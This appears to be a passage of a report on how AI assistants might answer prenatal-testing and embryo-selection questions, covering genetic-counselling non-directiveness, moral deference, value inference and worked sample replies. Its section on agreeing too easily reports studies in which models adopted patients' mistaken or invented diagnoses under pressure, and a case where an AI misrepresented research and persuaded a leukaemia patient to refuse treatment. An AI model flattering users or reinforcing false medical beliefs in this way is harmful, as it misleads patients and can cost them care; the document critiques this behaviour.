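The "what if" questions are central to what Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson call active non-directiveness. They think a counsellor should sometimes challenge patients and raise matters they have avoided, because simply carrying out a patient's first impulse would abandon her when she most needs help. This approach can be compatible with deliberate ignorance, which some people have good reasons to choose. They note that pregnant women often make a series of small decisions and put off the big one as long as possible, and they advise confronting these women only very gently.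 An assistant could likewise help the woman decide about amniocentesis today without asking whether she would end the pregnancy.

Professional codes broadly agree that counsellors should support clients' own decisions, but they don't all call this non-directiveness. The US National Society of Genetic Counselors' *Code of Ethics*, last revised in 2017, asks members to help clients make "informed decisions, free of coercion", to respect their beliefs and family relationships, and to refer them elsewhere if the counsellor's own values get in the way. It never mentions non-directiveness. The British equivalent, the Association of Genetic Nurses and Counsellors' *Code of Ethics* (2021), uses the phrase "informed independent decisions". In Germany and Switzerland, by contrast, the law requires non-directive counselling for prenatal tests. If a developer only tells an assistant to "be non-directive",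 the assistant has to work out what that means.

### When an offer sounds like advice

Critics argue that offering a test already suggests that a sensible person would take it. In a busy antenatal clinic, women can enter screening without noticing. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson warn against phrases such as "This test is to provide you with reassurance" and "Most people do this". They add that a woman who doesn't want to know can no longer give the risk of miscarriage as an excuse to her doctor or mother-in-law, because the newer test only requires a blood sample, which carries no such risk.

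Keeping quiet about a test would be worse, because she couldn't choose a test she had never heard of. An assistant can weaken the suggestion by describing what happens if she declines and why some women do. It can also avoid raising tests that have little to do with the question. If a couple asks how clinics check embryos for cystic fibrosis, adding a paragraph on IQ prediction might make IQ prediction seem like a normal part of IVF.

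### Do counsellors manage it, and do clients want it?

In a 2016 survey of 35 Polish clinical geneticists, nearly a third of those in the country, *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* found that all but one rated non-directiveness as important or very important. They agreed less about what counts as directive. While 77% said that answering a patient who asks "What would you do if you were in my position?" was directive, only 66% said the same of giving an overly optimistic or pessimistic picture of the diagnosis. That ordering seems backwards, since a patient can discount an opinion more easily than she can detect slanted facts.

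Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 geneticists for *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* and found that they used "non-directiveness" to describe very different practices. Some gave only neutral information. Others stated an opinion if parents asked, and a few thought they could steer parents towards the "right" decision as long as they didn't order it. One always disclosed an opinion because parents would read one into the conversation anyway. Another abandoned neutrality when a patient wanted a termination that the geneticist considered unjustified, though patients most need protection from a geneticist's values in that situation.

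Social conditions also affect what professionals say. In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, a participant admitted to giving "obviously directive suggestions" against raising a child with Down syndrome because families get too little support. A counsellor should mention the lack of support, but a family with savings and grandparents willing to help might weigh it differently.

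Many clients want a recommendation. German and Swiss experts interviewed for *‘It’s a nightmare’*, a study of consent to genetic testing in children, said that parents frequently ask "What would you do?" Some experts never answer, others answer when parents seem helpless, and some describe what other parents have chosen. A Swiss geneticist told Eichinger and colleagues that strict non-directiveness was "cruel for the patient".

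How a professional responds to the question may matter more than whether she says what she would choose. In *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses* (2020), Greve, Veach and colleagues showed 147 genetic counsellors and 201 women from the public a fictional prenatal consultation in which the patient asks "What would you do if you were me?" One experiment tested replies that disclosed an answer, and both groups rated personal answers that offered guidance or reassurance as most skilful. A separate experiment tested replies that didn't disclose an answer, and both groups preferred one that turned the conversation back to the patient in a reassuring way. The women were imagining a pregnancy, and they rated single replies instead of whole conversations. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can withhold a verdict without seeming cold if it offers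 help in the same reply.

### Whom an assistant could defer to

| Party | Reason to defer | Limit of their authority |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | She knows her own values and will live with the decision | She may have the medical facts wrong |
| The couple or family | They may raise the child together, and she may want to decide with them | They don't carry the pregnancy |
| The clinician | Training, and knowledge of the case | Medical training doesn't settle moral questions |
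| The law | It binds the clinic and the patient | A legal choice can be wrong, and an illegal one can be right |
| Disabled people | They know what their lives are like | They can't know what is best for this family |

Western medical ethics usually starts from the individual patient. The philosopher Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medicine often rests instead on a principle of family determination, under which the family as a whole makes the decision. Relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers developed, keep the individual as the one who decides but hold that people form and act on their values through relationships. On this view, a woman who talks to her sister before deciding may be more autonomous than one who decides alone, but relationships can also damage autonomy, for example if a husband threatens to leave. An assistant can therefore ask users whom they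 would like to involve, without assuming that the family should decide or that its influence is suspect.

Suppose the woman with the screening result wants amniocentesis so that she can prepare. Her husband wants her to end the pregnancy if the test confirms Down syndrome, and her geneticist sees no point in testing a woman who would continue the pregnancy anyway. The assistant should defer to the woman because the test and the pregnancy affect her body. British guidance, described in Progress Educational Trust's *New guidance on ethical issues in prenatal genetic diagnosis*, likewise tells doctors to manage such disagreements "while prioritising the pregnant woman's choice".

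Deferring to her doesn't give her access to the test. When the Polish geneticists answered their survey, a woman needed a referral to get invasive testing and a doctor's certificate to end a pregnancy because of a fetal condition. Many doctors relied on their own opinion of what counted as severe. An assistant can explain that her geneticist refused because of a judgement about what testing is for, not because of a medical finding about her, and that another clinic might agree to the test.

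People with Down syndrome have a different role, as witnesses. This means relying on their accounts of their lives and taking their objections seriously, but it doesn't require the woman to continue the pregnancy on their behalf. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson report that prenatal screening can add to the sadness of people who already feel devalued, but they don't think this gives those people a veto over screening.

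The Deaf couple are the ones asking for advice, and they also know deafness firsthand. A hearing doctor who tells them that deafness is a tragedy knows less about it than they do. But other deaf people have had different lives, and few of those Middleton and her colleagues surveyed would have made the same choice. Hearing children of deaf parents can also tell the couple what growing up between two languages was like.

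The couple may disagree. Before embryo transfer neither of them is pregnant, so the right to decide about one's own body doesn't settle the matter. In Britain, both people whose egg and sperm created an embryo must consent to its use, and either can withdraw consent until the transfer. If only one of them is using the assistant, an assistant that defers to the user may overlook a partner with an equal say.

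Nobody can ask the future child what they would want. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't close off important choices before the child can make them. The bioethicist Dena Davis used this argument in 1997 against parents who deliberately have a deaf child. The couple could reply that the embryo that will be deaf never had a hearing future for them to close off, which is a form of the non-identity problem. They could also say that a child who signs and reads has plenty of choices. An assistant that defers to the couple can still present Davis's argument, because they may want to consider it in making their decision.

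### Taking someone else's word on a moral question

So far the assistant has deferred to others, but when the woman asks "What would you do?", she may be offering to defer to the assistant.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Most people see nothing wrong with following the map, but many feel uneasy about following the moral app, even if they assume it is reliable. Philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", according to *A plea for moral deference*, which defends the practice.

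Alison Hills attributes the unease to a lack of understanding, since a person who accepts a bare verdict can't say why it is right or apply the reasons to her next decision. Howell connects it to virtue, because a belief that someone adopts on another's word may have little to do with her feelings, motives and other convictions. If the woman continues the pregnancy only because an app told her to, the answer may be little help when she is struggling two years later.

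Defenders of moral deference reply that people often ask wise friends for moral advice. David Enoch adds that if someone else is more likely to judge correctly, a person who insists on relying on her own judgement increases the risk that she will wrong others. He grants that understanding matters too, but thinks it would be self-indulgent to pursue it at their expense.

Enoch's argument is strong when we have good reason to think the adviser is more reliable. A Google Maps user finds out whether she has reached the restaurant, but she has no comparable way to check an assistant's opinion about ending a pregnancy. Someone who disagrees with that opinion will take it as evidence that the assistant is unreliable. People also disagree about who is exposed to the risk. A person who believes the fetus is already a child will think that ending the pregnancy may be a grave wrong, while someone else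 will consider it a private medical decision.

An assistant can help a pregnant woman decide about amniocentesis without asking her to trust its judgement. Saying "I'd have the amniocentesis" would suggest experience it doesn't have, since it has never been pregnant and won't raise the child. It can say that the test makes sense if knowing the result would change her plans or let her prepare, and that declining makes sense if losing the pregnancy would be worse for her than months of uncertainty. She can check these reasons against her own life. If she still asks for its opinion, there is a case for giving an honest one that makes the value judgement explicit. But developers have a stronger reason for restraint than a single doctor does, because one assistant advises so many people.

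### Agreeing too easily

Leaving a decision to someone can lead to telling her whatever she wants to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The best recent evidence in health concerns diagnosis, where an answer can be plainly wrong. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 written cases. Another model played the patient, described the symptoms and then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without adding any medical information. The models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the mistake was plausible, the rate averaged 32.1%, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 15.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7%.

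Some models accepted diseases the researchers had made up. Gemma 3 did so in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. A patient who expressed doubt without suggesting another diagnosis changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore be enough to make an assistant abandon a correct statement about a screening result.

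Manoranjan and colleagues also recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. The AI had misrepresented a study by two doctors, who contradicted it, but he kept refusing treatment until it was too late. The AI's repeated support for his belief did as much damage as its original mistake.

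Flattery about values is harder to detect because there is no agreed answer to check it against. Suppose the woman writes, an hour after getting her result, "I can't do this. I have to end it." A flattering assistant praises her for knowing her own mind, and would have praised her just as warmly if she had written that she would keep the baby whatever happened. A deferential assistant tells her that the decision is hers, that the result isn't a diagnosis and that she doesn't have to decide today. It can be kind without telling her she has chosen well.

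**False beliefs.** Her message may also rest on a mistake. If she thinks the blood test has proved that the fetus has Down syndrome, doing what she asks would not respect her values, because she might want something else if she knew that it hadn't proved this. The assistant should correct the error before it treats her choice as settled. It should then accept her answer, even if her decision stays the same, because raising new facts after every reply would be steering her.

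**Family pressure.** She might write "we've decided" when her husband has decided. An assistant sees only her words and can't arrange to talk to her alone, as a counsellor can. It can ask what she would choose if nobody else minded, and whether she feels safe disagreeing. It should interpret her answers carefully, since a woman who gives great weight to her parents' wishes may be acting on her own values. For the Deaf couple, pressure could come from hearing grandparents who want a hearing grandchild or from Deaf friends who want them to have a deaf child.

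An assistant that tells someone to talk to a genetic counsellor may be referring them to a professional they can't easily reach. Poland had only 114 clinical geneticists in 2016, about one for every 330,000 people. In Germany and Switzerland, genetic counselling has only begun to gain recognition as a separate profession. A woman who is 19 weeks pregnant and has a three-week wait for an appointment needs more than a referral. The assistant should explain what it can now, tell her which decisions have deadlines, suggest phone or video services, and help her write down questions for whichever doctor or midwife she can reach. It can't examine her, order amniocentesis or notice that she has started to cry, so it should also tell her what only a clinician can do.

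### Asking about values instead of guessing them

An assistant has to know someone's values to defer to them. It can ask, or it can infer them from details such as the person's religion or race. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Coherence* that such inferences can be badly wrong. They created 627 fictional women whose ages, races, religions and education matched those in a 2011 survey of American abortion patients, and had five models fill in a questionnaire about stigma as each woman.

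Four of the models gave Black women higher scores than white women for worry about being judged, although the real Black patients had scored lower than the white ones. All five portrayed women with only a high-school education as more isolated than women with some college, which was also the reverse of the survey result. The models did better on religion but sometimes exaggerated its effect. In the survey, very religious patients scored 0.26 points higher for self-judgement than somewhat religious ones, and one model made the difference 0.79. Asked whether they had withheld information about the abortion from someone close, 36% of the real patients answered "never", but none of the models' 9,401 answers was "never".

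The models were role-playing in a questionnaire rather than advising someone, and the survey predates the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the federal right to abortion. The study therefore doesn't show that these models harm users. But a model that assumes a Black woman fears judgement could bring up secrecy when she only asked about her test, implying she has something to hide.

Five reproductive-health experts who reviewed the results recommended using background information to decide what to ask. One said that because a history of several abortions can be a sign of partner violence, she might ask the patient about her relationship, but she wouldn't assume violence. Similarly, if the woman with the screening result mentions she is Catholic, an assistant can ask whether she would like to hear what the Church teaches about prenatal diagnosis, but it shouldn't assume she feels guilty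 for considering abortion.

Asking would still differ from inferring if the model were more accurate. Even if 90% of women with her background would continue the pregnancy, that figure describes other women, and the assistant learns what *she* wants from her answer. She can also refuse to answer a question or object to it, but she has no such opportunity when the assistant makes a hidden inference.

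Sharma and colleagues warn, however, that with each question the assistant asks a worried person to disclose more, possibly where somebody else can read it. They advise asking only what the immediate guidance requires. "What are your values?" is too vague to help, but "Would knowing for certain change what you do?" is short, and either answer helps her decide about amniocentesis.

### Predicting what a patient would want

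Some bioethicists want to infer the preferences of patients who can't speak for themselves. Relatives usually decide for an unconscious patient, but a 2006 review of 16 studies by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that would use the preferences of people with similar characteristics to estimate what a patient wants. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails and past medical decisions.

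The personalised version partly addresses the complaint that group statistics don't describe the individual, but other objections remain. A patient may not want an algorithm to decide for her even if it would predict her choice correctly, perhaps because she trusts her sister to decide and would accept her sister's mistakes. Her old emails may show what she once said about disability, but not what she would think after getting to know a disabled child. The tool would also need access to private messages, which often contain other people's secrets.

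For an unconscious patient, these objections have to be weighed against the errors relatives make, but everyone in the three example questions is conscious. A prediction that the woman would end the pregnancy would give her no reason to do it, and she might follow it because she thought it a better guide to her wishes than her own judgment. The assistant could use predictions more modestly, to notice a possible conflict and ask about it. For example, if she has said in earlier conversations that she dreads medical procedures and now asks for help booking an amniocentesis, the assistant could ask whether she wants to talk through the procedure first, and then help her book it if she says no.

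## Choosing and combining the approaches: three worked answers

A default, localization and deference fail in different ways, so a developer can combine them, using each for the part of a reply where its mistakes do the least damage.

| Approach | What it needs to know | Whom it serves badly | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | The facts, and which moral views count as reasonable | People whose view is missing from the reply, and people who want advice suited to them | The same slant reaches millions of people, and no single user can detect it |
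| Localization | Where the user and the clinic are, the current law and the local services | Migrants, minorities and anyone who disagrees with the majority | The assistant guesses the wrong country, relies on an old law or mistakes the majority's values for the user's |
| Deference | What the user values, and who has the right to decide | People who are misinformed, under pressure or hoping for guidance | The assistant flatters the user, or helps with a decision that rests on a mistake |

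Users are more likely to notice when an assistant gives them the wrong country's law than when it silently guesses their values, so it can adapt legal information to a country but should ask about values. Users also struggle to spot medical errors, but a developer can check medical facts against the research and correct them for everyone at once.

### A layered reply

One defensible design has five layers:

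1. Give everyone the same facts, and be equally honest with everyone about what nobody knows.
2. Add the law and services of the place where the user will have treatment. If that place is unclear and it matters, ask.
3. Ask one question about the user's values, chosen because the answer would affect what they do next.
4. Offer to explain the range of reasonable moral views, and do so if the user accepts.
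5. Follow a published policy on giving opinions.

Giving people "the same facts" means using the same evidence, even when the numbers differ between them. A positive blood screening for Down syndrome is more likely to be correct for a woman of 40 than for a woman of 30, and an assistant should tell them so. But it shouldn't describe the condition more gloomily to one of them because of where she lives.

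The assistant doesn't have to fit all the layers into one message. A frightened person may need two facts and a question first, and the rest later. Someone with settled beliefs may never want the range of views, but the assistant should still offer it, since a person who has heard only one view may not know to ask about others.

In the answers below, the assistant makes firm medical recommendations that apply regardless of what the user believes, such as confirming a screening result before acting on it. It doesn't say whether to continue a pregnancy or which kind of child to have. If a user asks for its opinion, it explains that it doesn't give one because it advises so many people, and offers to help work out which option best fits what the user has said matters to them. A developer could instead let the assistant share a moral view on request, as OpenAI's rules allow. Either way, users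 should be able to read the assistant's policy on sharing opinions.

Many people would reject this design. A Catholic who follows the Church's teaching may object that an assistant takes part in a grave wrong if it lists abortion as an option, however neutral its wording. A supporter of procreative beneficence may complain that the assistant mentions only on request the moral reason to select the child with the best prospects. Critics of prenatal testing who share Adrienne Asch's concerns could object even to the factual layer, because carefully explaining how to detect Down syndrome already implies that it is worth detecting. People who believe families should decide together may dislike a question addressed to one person, and some users just want to be told what to do.

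The design can meet some of these objections. A Catholic can ask for an answer based on Church teaching, and the assistant can ask about values by asking whom the user wants to involve. The design can't satisfy people who think the assistant should take their side with everyone, because their demands contradict one another. The best argument for it is that all these people would get accurate facts and could hear their own view described fairly, which they couldn't count on if one of the others had designed the assistant.

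### Question 1: IQ predictions for five embryos

The couple want to know whether to order IQ predictions and which embryo to transfer. Much depends on how large a gain they can expect. A common estimate of the average gain in IQ points from choosing the top-scoring of five embryos over a random one is

$$G = 1.16 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

- The 1.16 comes from the bell curve. If we repeatedly draw five values from one, the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With two embryos the number would be 0.56, and with ten it would be 1.54.
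- The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.
- $R^2$ is the share of the variance in IQ among unrelated people that the score predicts.
- We divide by 2 because the embryos are siblings. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance between siblings is half of that in the population. The square root converts variance back into standard deviations.

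If the score predicts 5% of the variance, $R^2$ is 0.05 and the gain is about 2.8 points.

This formula assumes that a difference in scores means as much between siblings as between strangers, which isn't true of IQ. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared unrelated people with 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from England and Wales. On a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction, the score's association with general cognitive ability in adulthood was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 between twins. For height, the figures were 0.61 and 0.53. Socioeconomic status explained most of the gap for cognitive and educational traits. The score partly reflects how well-off a child's family is, which can't help this couple choose between embryos.

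To correct the formula, we can replace the square root of $R^2$ with the association between siblings, $w$:

$$G = 1.16 \times 15 \times \frac{w}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 12.3\,w$$

| Score and measure of ability | Association between siblings | Average gain from five embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, childhood | 0.12 | 1.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, adulthood | 0.15 | 1.8 points |
| A commercial score, short reasoning test | 0.36 | 4.4 points |
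| The same commercial score, corrected for imprecise tests | 0.45 | 5.5 points |

The commercial score's developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a 13-question test lasting a few minutes. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, which makes the association between score and ability look weaker than it is, so the developers corrected for this and combined the result with a smaller American sample. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one quick test, but it depends on knowing how imprecise the test is. The figures from Lin and colleagues include no such correction, so they are probably a little low. However, the developers keep the details of their score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't verify its accuracy. An assistant could fairly tell the couple to expect an average gain of roughly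 2 to 5 points, depending on the score.

An average gain says little about one child. Siblings' IQs typically differ by about 12 points. If the association between siblings is 0.15, the top-scoring embryo would turn out to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen one of the other four about 56% of the time. At 0.45 it would happen about 69% of the time. (Both figures assume that siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5.)

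The embryo with the best score may also fail to implant, as the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) points out in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). If the couple then transfer the second-ranked embryo, they can expect only about 43% of the original gain. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* applied disease scores to embryos from real IVF cycles and found little scope for ranking when few embryos were suitable for transfer. If only two of the couple's five embryos were suitable, the expected IQ gain would fall by about half.

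The expected gain also depends on ancestry. In American data, the commercial score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the second figure comes from only 136 people. If it weakened as much between siblings, a gain of 5.5 points would shrink to 3.6 for African Americans and 3.2 for East Asian Americans. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* warns that scores based on today's adults may predict less well if the environment changes, and that selecting for one trait can shift another. Among the British siblings, those with higher commercial scores had more education and higher incomes, but the developers detected no difference in happiness, perhaps because the sample was too small.

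**Companies' claims.** Sellers may advertise a larger number that measures something other than the expected gain over a random embryo. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup* (Komando, 2026) also describes the number as a gap. If it is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten, the top embryo would exceed a random one by half that, or about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain would be 5.4 points. The claim also requires an association of about 0.44 between siblings, nearly three times what Lin and colleagues found in adults.

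Disease scores usually come in the same package, and percentages can also exaggerate their benefit. In ASRM's example, selection lowers the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. Because the disease is rare, that is only 0.12 percentage points, or about one child in 830.

#### How each approach would answer

A balanced default answer would explain all this and give the main arguments for and against, but it might not tell a couple in London that their clinic can't use the scores. A localized answer would include that fact, but if it were also adapted to local opinion, it would recommend the test more warmly in Singapore, where the test isn't permitted, than in the United States, where it is on sale. A deferential assistant would start from what the couple hope for and help them get it. If they had read about a 14-point gap and the assistant didn't correct this, it would help them buy the test for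 a benefit that doesn't exist.

A combined reply might read:

> If you transfer the embryo with the highest IQ score instead of a random one, the average gain is roughly 2 to 5 IQ points. The low figure comes from university research and the high one from a company's own score. Brothers and sisters often differ by 12 points or more, so the score could easily rank two of your embryos in the wrong order. It is also less accurate if your ancestry isn't mainly European. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises clinics not to offer this kind of test, and some countries don't allow it. Which country is your clinic in? It may help to decide before you pay which embryo you would transfer if the one with the highest IQ score also had the highest risk of heart disease. If the IQ score wouldn't change your choice, you may not need it. Your embryologist can tell you which embryos look most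 likely to lead to a birth, which these scores don't measure. I can also explain why people disagree about whether parents should use such scores.

The question about heart disease follows the advice of Dominic Wilkinson at the University of Oxford. If the couple want to hear the moral views, the assistant could mention a client who told NPR that it's hard to imagine not wanting a child to be a little sharper. It could also mention the bioethicist James Tabery's fear that parents will blame a child who doesn't live up to the score they paid for, and Fechtel's concern, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), that companies like Herasight draw parents into competition before a child is born.

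The designer still has to make several value choices. Writing "only 2 points" presents the gain as small, though the couple might consider it worthwhile. The sample reply also mentions ASRM's advice, which the couple didn't ask about. ASRM says trait selection is outside the scope of reproductive medicine, which is partly a moral judgement about what medicine is for, so the assistant should be ready to separate that judgement from the evidence about accuracy. The designer must also decide in advance whether the assistant will help the couple compare sellers if they go ahead.

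### Question 2: a screening result that suggests Down syndrome

The woman needs to know how likely it is that her result is correct. This depends on how good the test is and on how likely Down syndrome was before she took it:

$$\text{chance that a positive is correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance before the test, $s$ is the share of affected pregnancies that the test detects, and $f$ is the share of unaffected pregnancies that it wrongly flags. *Systematic evidence-based review* (Rose, Barrie and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of the newer DNA blood test in general pregnant populations and found that $s$ was 98.8% and $f$ was 0.04%. The table shows what would happen if 100,000 women took the test at each of two values of $p$, roughly those for a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old.

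| Per 100,000 pregnancies | Starting chance 1 in 1,000 | Starting chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies with Down syndrome | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct positive results | 99 | 988 |
| False positive results | 40 | 40 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 71% | 96% |

Both groups have the same number of false positives, but the older women have ten times as many correct positives, so a positive result is more likely to be correct for them. The false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.08%, so the chance that a positive result is correct ranges from 55% to 83% in the first group and from 93% to 98% in the second.

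Rose and colleagues also report that the test is 99.94% accurate for Down syndrome. This figure is correct but easy to misunderstand, because it is high mainly because nearly all women get a correct negative result. A 30-year-old with a positive result who reads "99.9% accurate" may conclude that her chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, when it is closer to 3 in 10. Across the studies that Rose and colleagues pooled, about 92% of positive results were correct, but that average doesn't apply to everyone because it covers women with very different starting chances of an affected pregnancy.

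The assistant also needs to know which blood test she had. Older tests measure proteins and hormones instead of DNA. Suppose one detects 90% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its positive results would be correct. If an assistant assumed the wrong kind of test, it could tell a woman that Down syndrome is probable when it is unlikely.

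#### From screening to diagnosis

False positives can have biological causes. *Therapeutic Termination of Pregnancy Under the Umbrella of Environmental, Socio-Economic Factors* lists several, including a twin that stopped developing early in pregnancy, a chromosomal condition or cancer in the mother, and a placenta whose chromosomes differ from those of the fetus. The review also mentions reports of women who ended pregnancies without a diagnostic test because someone had misinterpreted the screening result.

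Doctors usually perform amniocentesis from about 15 weeks. Chorionic villus sampling is available earlier, but it tests tissue from the placenta, so it can repeat the blood test's mistake if the placenta differs genetically from the fetus. The woman can ask her doctor whether this is a concern in her case and what the clinic's miscarriage rate is after these procedures. If she would rather not take that risk, she can have detailed scans and wait until the birth for certainty. The assistant shouldn't promise that any of this will reassure her, because Rose and colleagues found too little research to draw conclusions about screening's psychological effects.

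Even a diagnosis leaves a lot open. It can establish that the fetus has an extra chromosome 21, but it can't show how much help the child will need. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, notes that some children with Down syndrome have considerable disability while others lead relatively normal lives. A balanced description would cover at least the following:

- Everyone with the condition has some degree of learning disability. Some adults have jobs and live with a little support, and others need care all day.
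- About half are born with a heart defect. Scans find many of these before birth, and surgeons can repair most of them.
- Life expectancy in rich countries is now around 60, and Alzheimer's disease is common in later life.
- Many people with Down syndrome say they are happy, though the most positive surveys may not represent everyone.
- Families' experiences depend a great deal on the schools, money and help available where they live.

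#### Answering "What should I do?"

An assistant with a single default would give women everywhere this information in the same order. The information would be accurate, but a woman who got her result an hour ago might find it overwhelming. A localized assistant would also tell her where she can have amniocentesis and about any legal deadline. If it followed local opinion too, its advice would depend on where she lives. An assistant that deferred to her completely might respond to "I can't do this" by explaining how to arrange an abortion, before checking whether she knows that the result could be wrong.

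A combined first reply could be short:

> I can see why you want to know what to do. This result makes Down syndrome more likely, but it isn't a diagnosis. If you had the DNA blood test, about 7 in 10 positive results are correct for a 30-year-old and more than 9 in 10 for a 40-year-old. I'd urge you not to make a permanent decision based on this result alone. A test such as amniocentesis can tell you for certain, with a small risk of miscarriage. Would knowing for certain change what you do, or help you prepare? There's no wrong answer, and you can also decide not to have more tests. If you tell me how many weeks pregnant you are and where you live, I can explain your options and any deadlines. I can also tell you what life with Down syndrome is like, or help you write down questions for your doctor.

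If she says she would continue the pregnancy either way, the assistant can discuss whether a diagnosis would help her prepare, and tell her about heart scans and local parents' groups. If she says she would consider ending it, the assistant can explain the diagnostic tests, the legal options and where to find counselling. If she isn't sure, it can offer to describe how people with different views think about the decision. The assistant should give the same facts about Down syndrome in all three cases.

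The designer has to defend the sample reply's omission of abortion. Mentioning it straight away could suggest to a woman who had never considered it that abortion is what people normally choose. Leaving it out could delay someone close to a legal limit, or imply that the subject is shameful. The offer to explain deadlines is a vague compromise, though probably good enough at 10 weeks. At 19 weeks in a country with a limit of 20, the assistant should state the limit plainly, because she can ignore the information if she doesn't need it, while a delay could put her past the limit.

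### Question 3: choosing an embryo that will be deaf

For the Deaf couple, the genetics comes first, because it determines whether they have a choice at all. A genetic test of both partners can usually show which of these situations applies, if it finds a cause:

| Why the partners are deaf | What to expect in their embryos |
|---|---|
| Each has two faulty copies of the same recessive gene | All will be deaf |
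| Each has two faulty copies of a different recessive gene, and neither carries the other's variant | All will probably be hearing |
| One has a single copy of a dominant variant, and the other's deafness can't be inherited | About half will be deaf |
| Infection, injury or an unknown cause in both | Embryo testing can't help them choose |

When each embryo has a 50% chance of being deaf, five embryos will include at least one deaf and one hearing embryo about 94% of the time, since $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.94$. In the first two situations, the couple could go through IVF and expensive testing and find that their embryos don't differ in hearing status.

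A result for a single-gene condition is much more informative than a polygenic score for IQ. Capalbo and colleagues explain that laboratories test for variants that usually cause the condition directly and give a moderate to very high chance of developing it, whereas the common variants in a polygenic score each change the odds only slightly. Even so, some variants cause deafness that varies in severity or begins later in childhood, and an embryo predicted to hear could still become a deaf child because of an infection or a cause that nobody tested for.

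Some genes that cause deafness also affect more than hearing. Usher syndrome causes deafness and progressive loss of sight, which would make sign language harder to use. Jervell and Lange-Nielsen syndrome combines deafness with a heart rhythm disorder that can be fatal. A couple who want a deaf child may not want a child with either syndrome. An assistant that refused to discuss their request would keep them from learning about these risks.

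#### The strongest arguments on each side

The couple's best argument starts from the difficulties many deaf children face. Most have hearing parents who don't sign when the child is born, so they may get full access to a language late. This couple's child would have it from birth, along with parents who know how to handle schools, interpreters and prejudice. The child would exist only because of the choice and would probably be glad to be alive. The couple can also ask for equal treatment. If a hearing couple may choose an embryo that will be like them, a clinic that refuses the Deaf couple needs a reason that doesn't simply assume deafness is worse.

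The best argument against the choice is that the couple could have most of what they want with a hearing child. Hearing children of Deaf parents can grow up signing fluently and also have music, spoken conversation and a wider choice of work. A deaf child will face barriers that even devoted parents can't remove, and will face them because the parents preferred a deaf child. Cochlear implants are only a partial answer, because they work best for spoken language when a child gets them very young. The parents would have to decide, and they may not want an implant for a child they chose to be deaf.

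Neither side has a decisive reply. The couple can say that many hearing children of Deaf parents interpret for them and later drift away from the Deaf community, and their critics can answer that parents shouldn't choose a child's body to keep the child close. Research can estimate how common either experience is, but how much weight to give it is a value judgment.

#### How the approaches differ

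A default written by people who think of deafness only as a medical problem would discourage the couple, perhaps without its writers noticing. A balanced default would present both sides. The assistant must localize the law, because a British clinic can't choose a deaf embryo over a hearing one, while an American couple would need to find a willing clinic. Localizing values would fail this couple almost anywhere, because few people in any country, deaf or hearing, share their wish. An assistant that deferred to the couple would help them pursue the choice, while one that deferred to the clinic might end the conversation.

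The combined reply could be:

> Whether you can choose depends on why each of you is deaf. If you both have the same recessive form, all your embryos will be deaf. With other causes, they might all be hearing, or there could be some of each. A genetic test for the two of you can often show this before you start IVF. It's also worth finding out whether the gene affects anything besides hearing, since some forms of deafness come with sight loss or heart problems. The law can limit your choice too. In Britain, for example, a clinic can't choose a deaf embryo over a hearing one. Where would you have treatment? It may also help to talk about what you most want for your child, such as sharing your language or belonging to the Deaf community, and whether a hearing child who signs could have that too. People disagree strongly about this choice, including deaf people, and I can explain the main arguments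 on both sides if you'd like.

This reply favours one side when it asks the Deaf couple whether a hearing child who signs would also satisfy them, because the question raises the strongest argument against their choice before they have asked for any arguments. A designer can defend it as a question a good counsellor would ask. But to be fair, the assistant must then question a hearing couple who want to *avoid* a deaf child in the same way, for example by asking what they know about deaf people's lives. A designer who thinks that would be intrusive should also remove the question to the Deaf couple.

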